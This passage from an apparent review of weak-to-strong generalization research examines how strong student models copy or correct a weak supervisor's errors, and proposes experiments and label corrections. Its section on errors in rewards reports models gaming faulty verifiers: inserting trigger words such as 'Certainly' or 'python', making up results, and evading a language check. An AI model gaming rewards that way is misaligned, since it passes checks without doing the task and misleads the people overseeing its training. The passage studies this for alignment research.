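Here α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. The share of examples to which the student gives a different answer from at least one of their neighbours is r, and c measures how well the correctly labelled examples are connected to the mislabelled ones. Suppose the student answers a large set of correctly labelled examples correctly and consistently. If that set makes up half of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than c times half of the mislabelled ones.

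With α = 0.2, c = 0.8, d = 0.2 and r = 0, the limit is 0.16, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor. A student that copied every label would have d = 0, but it would give different answers to many neighbouring examples, which would raise r and therefore the limit.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on IMDb film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of each review. They counted two reviews as neighbours if one was a paraphrase of the other.

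| True class | Measured c | Supervisor's error rate | Upper limit from the theory | Student's error rate, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but did not reduce the number of errors on positive ones. If the errors on positive reviews had been random, a student with enough data should have corrected them too, since only a third of the labels were wrong. Perhaps positive reviews that use the word "horrible" also resemble negative reviews in other ways, which made the error easier for the student to learn.

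The results fit the theory, but they come from only two classes, which differ in error rate as well as in c. The search for the worst-connected set was also approximate, so the true value of c could be lower.

What a student copies also depends on how it represents the examples. Lang and colleagues describe a student whose input is only the set of words in a review. If the supervisor labels reviews by the words "incredible" and "horrible", this student can give all its weight to those two words and reproduce the rule perfectly, errors included. Reproducing the rule is much harder for a student that represents the meaning of the whole review.

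On this account, a student can correct a supervisor's errors on hard questions if they are scattered among similar questions that the supervisor labelled correctly. The student has little to correct them with if the supervisor fails on a whole topic, because few similar questions then have correct labels.

### Easy and hard features

A single question can also contain both easy and hard clues to its answer. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses this to explain how a student could learn something its supervisor cannot. In its mathematical model, some examples contain only easy clues, some only hard ones, and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that cannot use the hard clues. It labels examples with easy clues almost perfectly, but Oh, Song and Yun prove that it is wrong exactly half the time on examples with only hard clues.

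The majority label is useless on those last examples. But the student also sees examples with both kinds of clue, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy ones. The student is a more flexible network, so it can learn from these examples what the hard clues mean, and then use the hard clues where there are no easy ones.

In a simulation, 40% of the examples had only easy clues, 30% only hard ones and 30% both. The supervisor was right on 85.1% of test examples, about as well as it could have done. The student's results depended heavily on the number of weak labels:

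- With 75, it fitted the training labels perfectly but did about as well as its supervisor on new examples.
- With 2,000, it also fitted them perfectly and ended up more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect on new examples early in training, then got worse as training continued.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the third student got worse because of how it responds to wrong labels late in training. Once it fits the correct labels well, those labels have little further effect, and the wrong labels cause most of the remaining changes. To fit the wrong labels, the student has to give up some of what it has learned about the hard clues. Oh and colleagues prove that the student does well early on, but they show the later decline only by experiment.

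They looked for the same pattern in images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 almost to black, joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even, and trained models to tell whether each pair was odd or even. The student did worse than its supervisor with 500 weak labels (84.6% against 86.1%), better with 1,000 (88.3% against 85.9%), and only slightly better with 2,500 (86.6% against 85.9%). This agrees with the theory, but the fall in the gain between 1,000 and 2,500 labels could easily be due to chance, because there were only five runs of each size and the student's accuracy varied by 1 to 4 percentage points between runs.

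The student may also know the hard part of a task before training starts. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, so a pretrained student may already be capable of it. Vocabulary and grammar are easier, but the student has to learn them for this language. In their mathematical version, the supervisor learns only the easy part from gold labels. After one step of training on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned the easy part and kept the hard part. They warn that too much training on these labels could make the student forget the hard part.

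They also analyse a simpler case, in which the supervisor and student are both linear models with a penalty on large weights. The supervisor's training labels contain random noise. If its penalty was too small, it has fitted some of this noise, and the student can do better by applying a suitable penalty. If the supervisor's penalty was ideal or too large, the student can't do better with the same kind of penalty. A penalty that is too large causes a systematic error by pulling all the supervisor's estimates towards zero, and shrinking them further makes this error worse. But a student whose pretraining points it towards the right solution can improve even on a supervisor with the ideal penalty.

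In all of these explanations, a student can correct errors on hard questions when it has another way to reach the right answer, which might be similar questions with correct labels, examples that combine easy and hard clues, or what it learned in pretraining. In all of them, longer training on weak labels can also undo the benefit. But the two papers on easy and hard features prove their results for very small networks and artificial data, so they show what could happen in a large language model and not how often it does.

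### Errors in rewards

Much of today's model training uses rewards instead of labels. The model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier is the weak supervisor in this setup. Its error is a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a correct one.

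A student that trains on labels gets a fixed set of errors, but a model that trains on rewards affects the verifier's error rate because it produces the answers that the verifier scores. The model can learn to produce more of the answers on which the verifier fails, which raises the error rate during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how much the pattern of a verifier's errors matters. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both started out solving about 20% of the problems and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. The researchers then built different errors into the verifier and tracked how many problems the models really solved:

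| Verifier's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random, affecting 20% or 50% of right or wrong answers | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formula format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower at first, then improves |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Stops improving too early |
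| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost no correct answers |

The results for random errors agree with an earlier theoretical finding, cited by Egashira and colleagues, that a model can learn perfectly despite random errors as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones at the same rate, this condition holds when that rate is below one half, the same limit as in the majority argument.

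Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage, because the models learned to avoid them. In one extreme case, the verifier that rejected English marked almost every correct answer wrong at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fill its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector fail. The models could avoid the error because they could express a correct answer in several ways. If a verifier rejected every answer to a whole type of problem, the models would have nothing to learn from on those problems.

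Systematic false positives were far more harmful. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, and the models in these experiments wrote four answers to each problem. Suppose one answer is correct, one is wrong but contains "Certainly", and the other two are wrong without it. The first two get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so training encourages the word as strongly as the correct answer. Once all four answers contain the word, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers, this point came after about 50 of the 500 training steps.

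Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic properly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code that nobody ran and then made up a result. The two words had different effects because the false reward encouraged a whole way of answering along with each word, and the way that came with "python" was incompatible with getting the sum right.

Egashira and colleagues measured this by checking whether answers containing a given phrase would score above or below average with a perfect verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Initially common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse. Common phrases that tended to appear in better answers usually only stopped the improvement early. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers usually disappeared before they did any damage.

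The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the truth on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it started with fewer false positives. The one-sided verifier still led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the model to answer consistently too high or too low.

When a perfect verifier was used for one step in ten, models that would have stopped improving mostly recovered, but preventing collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that triggered the false reward and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers.

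These experiments use one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers wrote. The errors depend on the model's answer, not on how hard the problem is. Real verifiers may fail in several ways at once and more often on difficult problems.

Difficulty could still make false positives more dangerous, because correct answers become rarer. If a model solves 20% of problems and writes four answers to each, it has a 59% chance of getting at least one right. If it solves only 2%, the chance is 8%. At either success rate, a trigger phrase that appears in 10% of its answers would appear at least once in 34% of the groups of four. On the harder problems, the model would be rewarded for the phrase much more often than for a correct answer. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, but varying the difficulty of the sums in their experiment would be a simple test.

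## Telling copied errors from questions both models find hard

When researchers plant errors in the labels, they know which of the student's wrong answers came from those errors. This is much harder to tell with ordinary weak labels. A student that gives the same wrong answer as its supervisor may have copied it from the weak labels, or the question may be hard for both models and the student would have made the same mistake without those labels. Such shared failures should be more common on hard questions, so a simple count of matching errors can suggest that students copy more on hard questions even if they don't.

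### Accuracy that falls during training

Some of the best evidence of copying comes from how students' performance changes during training. On the ChatGPT preference data, Burns and colleagues found that students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, well before finishing one pass through the data. Students only slightly larger usually kept improving. The decline probably didn't come from memorising individual labels, because it began before the students had seen any label twice.

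They estimated the harm from training too long on weak labels by stopping training when the student did best on gold labels. This method couldn't be used in practice, because there would be no gold labels to check against, and picking the best of several noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the benefit. Stopping at that point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, stopping when the student best matched the weak labels raised PGR by only about 5 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and also recommends against training too long on weak labels.

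The test questions stay the same while the student gets worse at them, so difficulty can't explain the decline. The student could be copying the supervisor's errors, but it could also be forgetting things it knew before. To tell which, one would have to check whether its new mistakes fall mainly on questions the supervisor also gets wrong.

Removing doubtful labels sometimes helps a lot. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on all of its supervisor's solutions to GSM8K problems, PGR was only 7%. It rose to 99% when they kept only the problems on which the supervisor answered consistently. The problems they kept were easier on average, so the labels they removed came mostly from harder ones. Wrong labels on hard problems therefore probably caused much of the loss in performance, but they could have done so by making training noisier, without the student copying any particular mistake.

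EleutherAI, a research group, had less success with filtering. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and stopped training at the point where the student best matched a separate set of weak labels. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The team measured performance by how reliably a model ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions, so its PGR figures aren't directly comparable with those based on accuracy.

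The team then tried removing the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal representations, but this worked worse than ordinary training. Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers didn't consistently help either. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference could be due to chance. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. A positive PGR means that the student outperformed its supervisor, but it doesn't measure how many of the student's remaining errors were copied from the supervisor.

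### Agreement with the supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. With ordinary training, agreement was high on every task and at every model size, and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, so any higher agreement means the two share some errors.

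On yes/no questions, three published figures are enough to calculate how many:

shared errors = (1 + agreement − student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / 2

Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, its student is right on 80%, and they agree on 80%. Both are then wrong on 15% of the questions, which is half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues take the high agreement they find as a sign that students imitate their supervisors' errors, but agreement also includes hard questions that each model would get wrong on its own.

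They also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This surprised them, because larger models have more capacity to learn the errors and the researchers had not stopped training early. They suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to learn, at least from limited data. Earlier research had found that models often reproduce other models' answers poorly, even when they have the capacity to match them.

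However, a fall in agreement with the supervisor's errors doesn't by itself mean less copying. A student that disagrees with a wrong answer to a yes/no question is right, and larger models are right more often whatever labels they train on. Suppose a small student repeats 60% of its supervisor's errors, and the same model trained on gold labels makes 45% of them. For a large student, the figures are 40% and 15%. In this invented example, agreement with the errors falls by 20 points as the student gets larger, but the share of errors that gold labels would have prevented rises from 15% to 25%.

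The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions that the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student gave the correct answer more often than it gave the supervisor's answer, even though it was trained on the supervisor's answers.

Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than the students in their experiments imitated small models. People who could do the experimental tasks also wrote much of the text used in pretraining, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. Knowledge beyond human ability may be harder to elicit because no one has written it down. For both reasons, future models may be worse at resisting human supervisors' errors than these students were at resisting errors from small models.

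### The strong ceiling as a control

Without gold labels, we can't tell whether a student's disagreements with its supervisor are improvements. Li and Cai prove this using two artificial cases with the same questions, weak labels and trained student, but different true answers. We couldn't tell these cases apart with any amount of unlabelled data. The student disagrees with its supervisor by the same amount in both, but its average squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other.

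If we have gold labels, we can use the strong ceiling to estimate how many of the supervisor's errors the student would have made anyway. The ceiling never trained on the weak labels, so if it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor, those labels may not have caused the student's mistake.

In the pool of 1,000 questions from the start, the supervisor made 30 errors on easy questions and 45 on hard ones. Suppose that we test a student and a ceiling on these questions and get the following results:

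| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors | 30 | 45 |
| Errors the student repeats | 9 (30%) | 30 (67%) |
| Errors the ceiling repeats | 1 (3%) | 18 (40%) |
| Student's excess over the ceiling | 8 (27 points) | 12 (27 points) |
| Errors the ceiling avoids | 29 | 27 |
| Excess as a share of these | 28% | 44% |

By raw agreement, the student seems to copy errors more than twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones, but subtracting the ceiling's rate leaves an excess of 27 percentage points in both bins. However, the ceiling itself makes 18 of the supervisor's 45 errors on hard questions, which leaves less room for copying there. As a share of the errors that the ceiling avoids, the excess is 44% on hard questions and 28% on easy ones.

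The last measure is the right one if the student adopts the supervisor's answer with probability q and otherwise answers as the ceiling would. If the ceiling repeats a fraction c of the supervisor's errors, such a student repeats c + q(1 − c) of them. Solving for q gives the share in the last row, so this student would be more likely to copy on hard questions. The excess in percentage points measures something more practical, the number of extra mistakes the student makes for each mistake by the supervisor.

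Comparing odds, as many standard statistical models do, would reverse the conclusion. The student's odds of repeating an error are 3 times the ceiling's on hard questions and about 12 times on easy ones. The number of extra mistakes per question, however, is far higher on hard questions (12 in 100) than on easy ones (8 in 600), mainly because the supervisor is wrong much more often on hard questions. A claim that students copy more on hard questions therefore means little without the scale used to measure copying. Publishing the counts would let readers calculate all of these measures.

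### What happens to the errors that the ceiling avoids

Goel and colleagues made this comparison with real models but didn't separate easy questions from hard ones. They tested 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 yes/no tasks using the confidence loss, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. They divided the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling were each right. The group sizes below are estimates from the models' average accuracies.

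| Supervisor | Ceiling | Share of questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

On these estimates, the student repeats about 59% of the supervisor's errors, and the ceiling model makes about 52% of the same errors. The difference is about 7 percentage points, so most of the raw agreement would probably have occurred without the weak labels. The student was trained with the confidence loss, which discourages copying, so ordinary training would probably produce a larger difference.

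The student repeats 28% of the errors that the ceiling avoids, but it also corrects 12% of the errors that the ceiling makes. Subtracting the corrected errors from the repeated ones leaves a net excess of about 15% of the errors that the ceiling avoids. The invented example gave only totals, so it had no such difference. A real experiment should report both figures.

Some of the 28% is also due to chance. When Goel and colleagues trained models on a different random half of the gold labels, 10% to 11% of their answers changed. If about half of these changes were from right to wrong, a second ceiling model would fail about 5% of all questions that the first got right. The errors that the student repeats and the ceiling avoids make up only about 3% of all questions. We would need to know how often a second ceiling fails on those same questions to tell how much of the 28% is copying.

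The student's own training questions give better evidence of copying. On these, the student repeated 44% of the supervisor's errors that the ceiling avoided, compared with 28% on test questions. Neither the supervisor nor the ceiling had trained on either set, and the sets should be about equally difficult, so the extra 16 percentage points almost certainly come from training on those particular wrong labels. This shows that the student copied individual labels, but not that it learned a pattern of errors it would apply to new questions.

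Following the supervisor also has benefits. When the ceiling was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time if the supervisor was right and 12% of the time if the supervisor was also wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks. But questions the supervisor can answer are probably also easier, so difficulty may explain part of the difference.

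If the supervisor passes on knowledge, students should gain most from supervisors whose errors differ from their own. To test this, Goel and colleagues used CAPA to measure how similar each supervisor was to its student before weak-to-strong training. The less similar the two were, the more the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. After they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the models, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

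Goel and colleagues don't claim that dissimilarity causes the gains. Similarity varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models on the same task, so some other property of the tasks could explain both the dissimilarity and the gains. For example, a student that hasn't yet learned a task will resemble its supervisor less and have more room to improve. The researchers also left out three weak models after finding that students sometimes got worse when trained on those models' labels, so the results may not apply to very poor supervisors.

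### Why the ceiling is an imperfect control

Unlike the student, the ceiling trained on gold labels. This kept it from seeing wrong labels, but it may also have taught it things about hard questions that the student had no chance to learn. If so, the student would repeat some of the supervisor's errors because it lacked that knowledge, and the comparison would wrongly count them as copied.

The untrained model is a useful second control because it has seen neither kind of label. Suppose it makes 25 of the supervisor's 45 hard errors in the example above. The student makes 30 of them, which is only 5 more than the untrained model but 12 more than the ceiling. However, an untrained model may also fail because it doesn't understand the task. Burns and colleagues found that most of their models did poorly when they were only prompted, while the largest did much better. The untrained model is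 therefore a fairer control for large students than for small ones.

Comparison with the ceiling model can also miss copying. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the ceiling model was trained on the same gold-labelled questions as the supervisor, so both could have learned the same systematic error from them. If the student then learned that error from the supervisor, the comparison would count it as a shared failure.

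The student can also score above the ceiling. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, the student reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a PGR of about 121%, which puts the ceiling at about 80.4%. The student had learned from complete solutions written by models, which may have suited it better than the solutions supplied with the dataset. If the two sets of labels differ in style as well as correctness, comparing the student with the ceiling measures the effect of both.

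### An experiment that could separate them

No published study seems to report separately, for easy and hard questions, how often students repeat their supervisors' errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) comes close by dividing the data into examples with only easy clues, only hard clues, or both. In its artificial data, most of the student's gain comes from the examples with only hard clues. But a gain in accuracy doesn't show which of the remaining errors are copied from the supervisor.

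The experiment would need questions with at least four options, so that a model can be wrong without matching the supervisor's wrong answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows why this matters, although it exposed a model to errors through its prompt, by having it continue another model's incorrect solution, rather than through training. As the model saw more of that solution, its failure rate rose from 18% to 71%, and the share of all attempts that ended in the other model's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Of the 53 extra failures per 100 attempts, about 34 gave the other model's answer and 19 gave a different wrong one, but a yes/no test would have counted all 53 as copies.

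The researchers would fix the difficulty bins in advance, using human ratings or results from models not otherwise used in the experiment. The bins should be narrow. Each should have the same number of training questions, because students average out random errors better when they have more labels. The researchers would also have to check the gold labels in the hardest bin.

Training would follow the usual weak-to-strong procedure, and the researchers would compare four versions of the strong model on new test questions:

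- the untrained model
- the student, trained on the weak labels
- the ceiling, trained on gold labels for the same questions
- a second student, trained on gold labels with random errors added.

The second student's labels would have the same error rate as the weak labels in each difficulty bin, but the researchers would choose the mislabelled questions and the wrong options at random. The two sets of labels would then differ only in the pattern of their errors. All labels should have the same format, because a probability from the supervisor carries more information than a plain answer. The researchers should train each student several times to show how much the results vary by chance.

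The main measurement would be how often each version gives the supervisor's wrong option on test questions that the supervisor got wrong:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four versions give it equally often | Shared failure |
| The ceiling gives it less often than the other three, which are about equal | Gold labels taught the ceiling something the others didn't know |
| Both students give it equally often, and more often than the untrained model and the ceiling | Noisy labels made the students worse, whatever the pattern of errors |
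| The first student gives it more often than any other version | The student copied the supervisor's pattern of errors |

Comparing the last result across bins would show whether copying increases with difficulty. Evidence of an increase would be most convincing if the difference between the two students grew both in percentage points and as a share of the errors that the second student avoids.

The test would need many more questions than the invented pool contains. In that pool, the difference between 44% and 28% has a standard error of about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the test would need about 460 hard test questions and 2,550 easy ones. It needs so many easy ones because the supervisor gets only 5% of them wrong.

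A second supervisor with similar accuracy but different wrong answers would make the test stronger. Suppose supervisor A's student gives A's wrong option on 40% of A's errors, and supervisor B's student gives that same option on 25% of those questions. Both students started as the same model and answered the same questions, so the 15-point difference must come from the labels or from chance variation in training. This comparison wouldn't depend on the ceiling.

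Anthropic has released datasets, baselines and a software environment for weak-to-strong research, which could save some of the work. The experiment would cost more with human supervisors, because people would have to label thousands of training and test questions. But it would directly test whether students imitate people's errors more readily than small models' errors, as Burns and colleagues fear.

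## Using error rates measured on easy questions to correct labels on hard ones

That experiment would show whether a student copies its supervisor's errors, but it wouldn't improve the labels. One way to improve them is to measure how often the supervisor is wrong and allow for this in training. That takes gold labels, which are easiest to get for easy questions because people answer those quickly and agree on the answers. The natural course is to measure the error rate on easy questions, or train a model on them to recognise wrong labels, and then apply the result to hard questions. In the pool of 1,000 questions, using the easy-question error rate for hard questions would mean assuming that 5% of the labels are wrong when 45% are.

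### Loss correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a small set of gold labels to correct for errors in a much larger set of unreliable ones. Their method, Gold Loss Correction, relies on a table of label-flip probabilities:

C(i, j) = probability that the weak label is j when the true answer is i

If a yes/no supervisor is wrong 5% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, the table has 0.95 for each correct label and 0.05 for each wrong one.

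To fill in the table, they first train a classifier on the weak labels to predict which label the supervisor would give any example. They then run it on the gold-labelled examples and set C(i, j) to the average probability it gives label j across the examples whose true answer is i.

The final model trains on the weak labels through the table. It estimates the true answer, and the table converts the estimate into a prediction of the weak label:

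P(weak label is j) = sum over i of C(i, j) × P(true answer is i)

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.2 and the error rate is 5%, the predicted probability of a "true" label from the supervisor is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. Training compares this prediction with the supervisor's actual label, so the model can fit the weak labels well and still give the right answers. Training uses the gold-labelled examples without this adjustment.

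The method greatly reduced test error in experiments with artificial label errors. On film reviews, with gold labels for 5% of the training data, Hendrycks and colleagues swapped positive and negative labels at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. Test error averaged 49% without correction, 37% with the gold labels alone and 25% with the table. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 53%, 40% and 7%. The table can help even when most labels are wrong. For instance, if a yes/no supervisor is always wrong, the table reverses every label.

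But the table has only one row for each true answer, so it gives the same error rate to every question with that answer. That assumption held in these tests because the researchers generated the errors from such a table and chose the gold-labelled examples at random from the same data. Training directly on those examples lets the method handle some variation between questions, though most of its benefit seems to come from the table. The tests don't show what happens when the gold-labelled examples are easier than the rest.

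### An easy error rate applied to a hard label

Suppose a weak supervisor labels a hard statement "true", while the strong model gives "false" a probability of 80%. If the supervisor's error rate is e, Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(true) = 0.2 × (1 − e) / (0.2 × (1 − e) + 0.8 × e)

| Error rate used | Combined probability of "true" |
|---|---|
| 5%, from easy questions | 83% |
| 13.5%, the average for the whole pool | 62% |
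| 45%, from hard questions | 23% |

The supervisor's label should override the strong model's answer only if the supervisor's error rate is below 20%. With the supervisor's actual error rate on hard questions, the label barely changes the strong model's estimate. Using the error rate on easy questions, or the average for the whole pool, wrongly causes the label to override the strong model's answer.

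On 100 hard statements where the strong model is 80% confident and gets 80 right, a relabelling program that used the 5% error rate would side with the supervisor in every disagreement. Its labels would match the supervisor's, so 55 would be correct, compared with 80 if it had used the strong model's labels instead.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor's errors are independent of the strong model's once we know the true answer. Shared failures break this assumption. Suppose the supervisor makes 45 errors on these 100 statements, including all 20 on which the strong model is wrong. The two then agree on 75 statements and are right on 55 of those, or 73%. Agreement should therefore lower our confidence in the strong model's answer from 80% to 73%, but the formula would raise it to 83%, even with the correct supervisor error rate of 45%.

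### Differences within a difficulty bin

Using a separate error rate for each difficulty bin would fix the first problem, but it would still miss systematic errors inside a bin. The invented bin described earlier, with a 45% error rate, contained two equal groups of questions, A with 5% wrong labels and B with 85%. In the example above, the combined probability of "true" should be 83% for a statement in group A and 4% for one in group B, but the bin's average error rate gives 23% for both.

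Loss correction can make such errors worse. Suppose the true answer to every question in a group is "false", and the student can recognise the group. The table shows the probability of "true" that best fits the weak labels:

| Error rate in the flip table | Group A, 5% wrong | Random errors, 45% wrong | Group B, 85% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 45% | 85% |
| 5%, from easy questions | 0% | 44% | 89% |
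| 45%, the bin's average | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Correcting the labels with the easy error rate removes almost none of the random errors. Correcting them with the bin's average error rate removes all of them, but makes the student certain of the wrong answer in group B. With a 45% error rate in the table, the supervisor would be expected to label at most 55% of any group "true", even if every answer were true. When 85% of the labels are "true", the student matches them as closely as it can by becoming completely certain that the answer is true.

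Correcting for a high error rate also magnifies sampling noise. Among 100 hard labels, the share labeled "true" has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A 5-point difference in that share changes the student's best-fitting probability by 50 points if the error rate in the table is 45%, but by less than 6 points if it is 5%.

A few gold labels for hard questions would be enough to distinguish a 45% error rate from a 5% one. In a random sample of 20, we would expect nine of the weak supervisor's labels to be wrong rather than one. Finding groups A and B would take many more gold labels, and someone would first have to think of a feature that separates the groups.

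### Training only on easy questions

Another option is to leave out the hard labels and rely on the student to apply what it learns from easy questions to hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this by training models on either easy or hard examples with correct labels and comparing their accuracy on hard questions. They reported the improvement over the untrained model from easy examples as a fraction of the improvement from hard examples.

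In the main experiments, Llama-2-70b got 72% to 100% of the benefit from a few easy examples in its prompt. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The result was 96% ± 10 percentage points for grade levels in ARC, but 72% ± 93 points for StrategyQA, so easy examples may have given no benefit there.

Hase and colleagues then added wrong labels to the MMLU science questions, making hard labels wrong twice as often as easy ones, and trained a linear probe. Training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. They consider these error rates realistic, given how often experts get MMLU and GPQA questions wrong.

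In the pool of 1,000 questions, the supervisor errs nine times as often on hard questions as on easy ones, which should favour easy data even more. But the experiment varied only how often labels were wrong. Whether the errors follow a pattern probably also affects the point at which easy data becomes more useful than hard data.

The benefit shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science, high-school examples in the prompt gave 97% of the benefit of college examples, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. This decline may be small in practice, because examples raised accuracy on the MMLU science questions as a whole from 48% to 57%. If the gain on college questions was similar, the drop from 74% to 57% lowered accuracy by only about one and a half percentage points.

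Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. If so, the method will fail where the model lacks that knowledge. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining. Because they needed gold labels to score answers to the hard questions, they couldn't test questions that nobody can reliably answer.

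Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result in chess, where training students on easy puzzles did not improve their performance on the hardest ones. The difference in difficulty was large. Their highest cut-off for an easy puzzle was a rating of 1,300, and a player with that rating has less than a 2% chance of solving a puzzle rated 2,000. Hard puzzles may require long calculations that easy ones don't, so a student trained only on easy puzzles would get no practice at them.

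One could also combine gold labels for easy questions with weak labels for hard ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) mathematically analyses similar mixtures, which combine data from a source domain with weak labels from the target domain. Both sets are biased in its framework, so mixing them does not generally give the right answer, even with unlimited data. For example, if one set gives estimates that are 2 too low and the other gives estimates that are 1 too high, a weight of one third on the first would cancel the errors. But choosing that weight requires knowing both biases, and if both estimates are too high, no mixture will work.

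### Filtering out doubtful labels

Filtering keeps the weak labels most likely to be correct, but selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence helped Burns and colleagues' students only when the labels were very poor. This makes sense if many of the errors are random. When only 60% of yes/no labels are correct, the student needs many of them to find the right answer, so removing errors helps a lot. When 80% are correct, the student can average out random errors more easily, but filtering still removes training questions, especially hard ones.

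Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the supervisor's confidence with a trust function, a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal representation at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on questions with gold labels, used it to score weak labels on other questions, and gave the student only the highest-scoring labels.

The scores carry over better when the new questions resemble the training questions. After training on MMLU, the trust function gave a correct label a higher score than a wrong one about 92% of the time on five other multiple-choice datasets. After training on chess, it did so only 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions, compared with 50% for random scores.

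The researchers also trained a trust function on MATH and applied it to Omni-MATH, a harder set of olympiad-level problems. The table gives their results for the smallest supervisor, Qwen3-1.7B. An answer counts as correct if it passed either of their two automatic checks.

| Difficulty | Problems | Labels kept | Share kept | Kept labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 71% | 80% |
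| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 19% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 2% | 21% |
| All | 2,749 | 416 | 15% | 69% |

The two hardest groups contain two thirds of the problems but only an eighth of the labels that the filter kept. The filter discarded nearly all the hard problems, and most of the labels for the few that remained were wrong. Larger supervisors did better, but only 42% to 45% of the labels kept in these groups were correct.

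The students still learned a lot. When Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B with filtered labels, the student's score on AIME, a difficult maths competition, rose from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% with gold labels. Unfiltered labels raised it to 26.0%, so filtering added little.

Filtering the labels mattered much more when a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. The researchers trained the trust function on GSM8K, which is easier, and used it to keep only 500 of about 7,500 labels. The student's score rose from 45.8% to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with gold labels, while randomly chosen weak labels lowered the score to 43.0%. A filter trained on easier questions can therefore work on harder ones, at least when it is very selective.

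### Whether easier questions explain the benefit

Filtering changes both the accuracy of the labels and the difficulty of the questions, so either could explain why students improve. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried to separate the two with chess puzzles, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the supervisor. The trust function favoured puzzles with lower ratings. As one control, the researchers selected puzzles at random but with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set. As another, they kept the filtered puzzles and gave them gold labels. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles:

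| Training puzzles and labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
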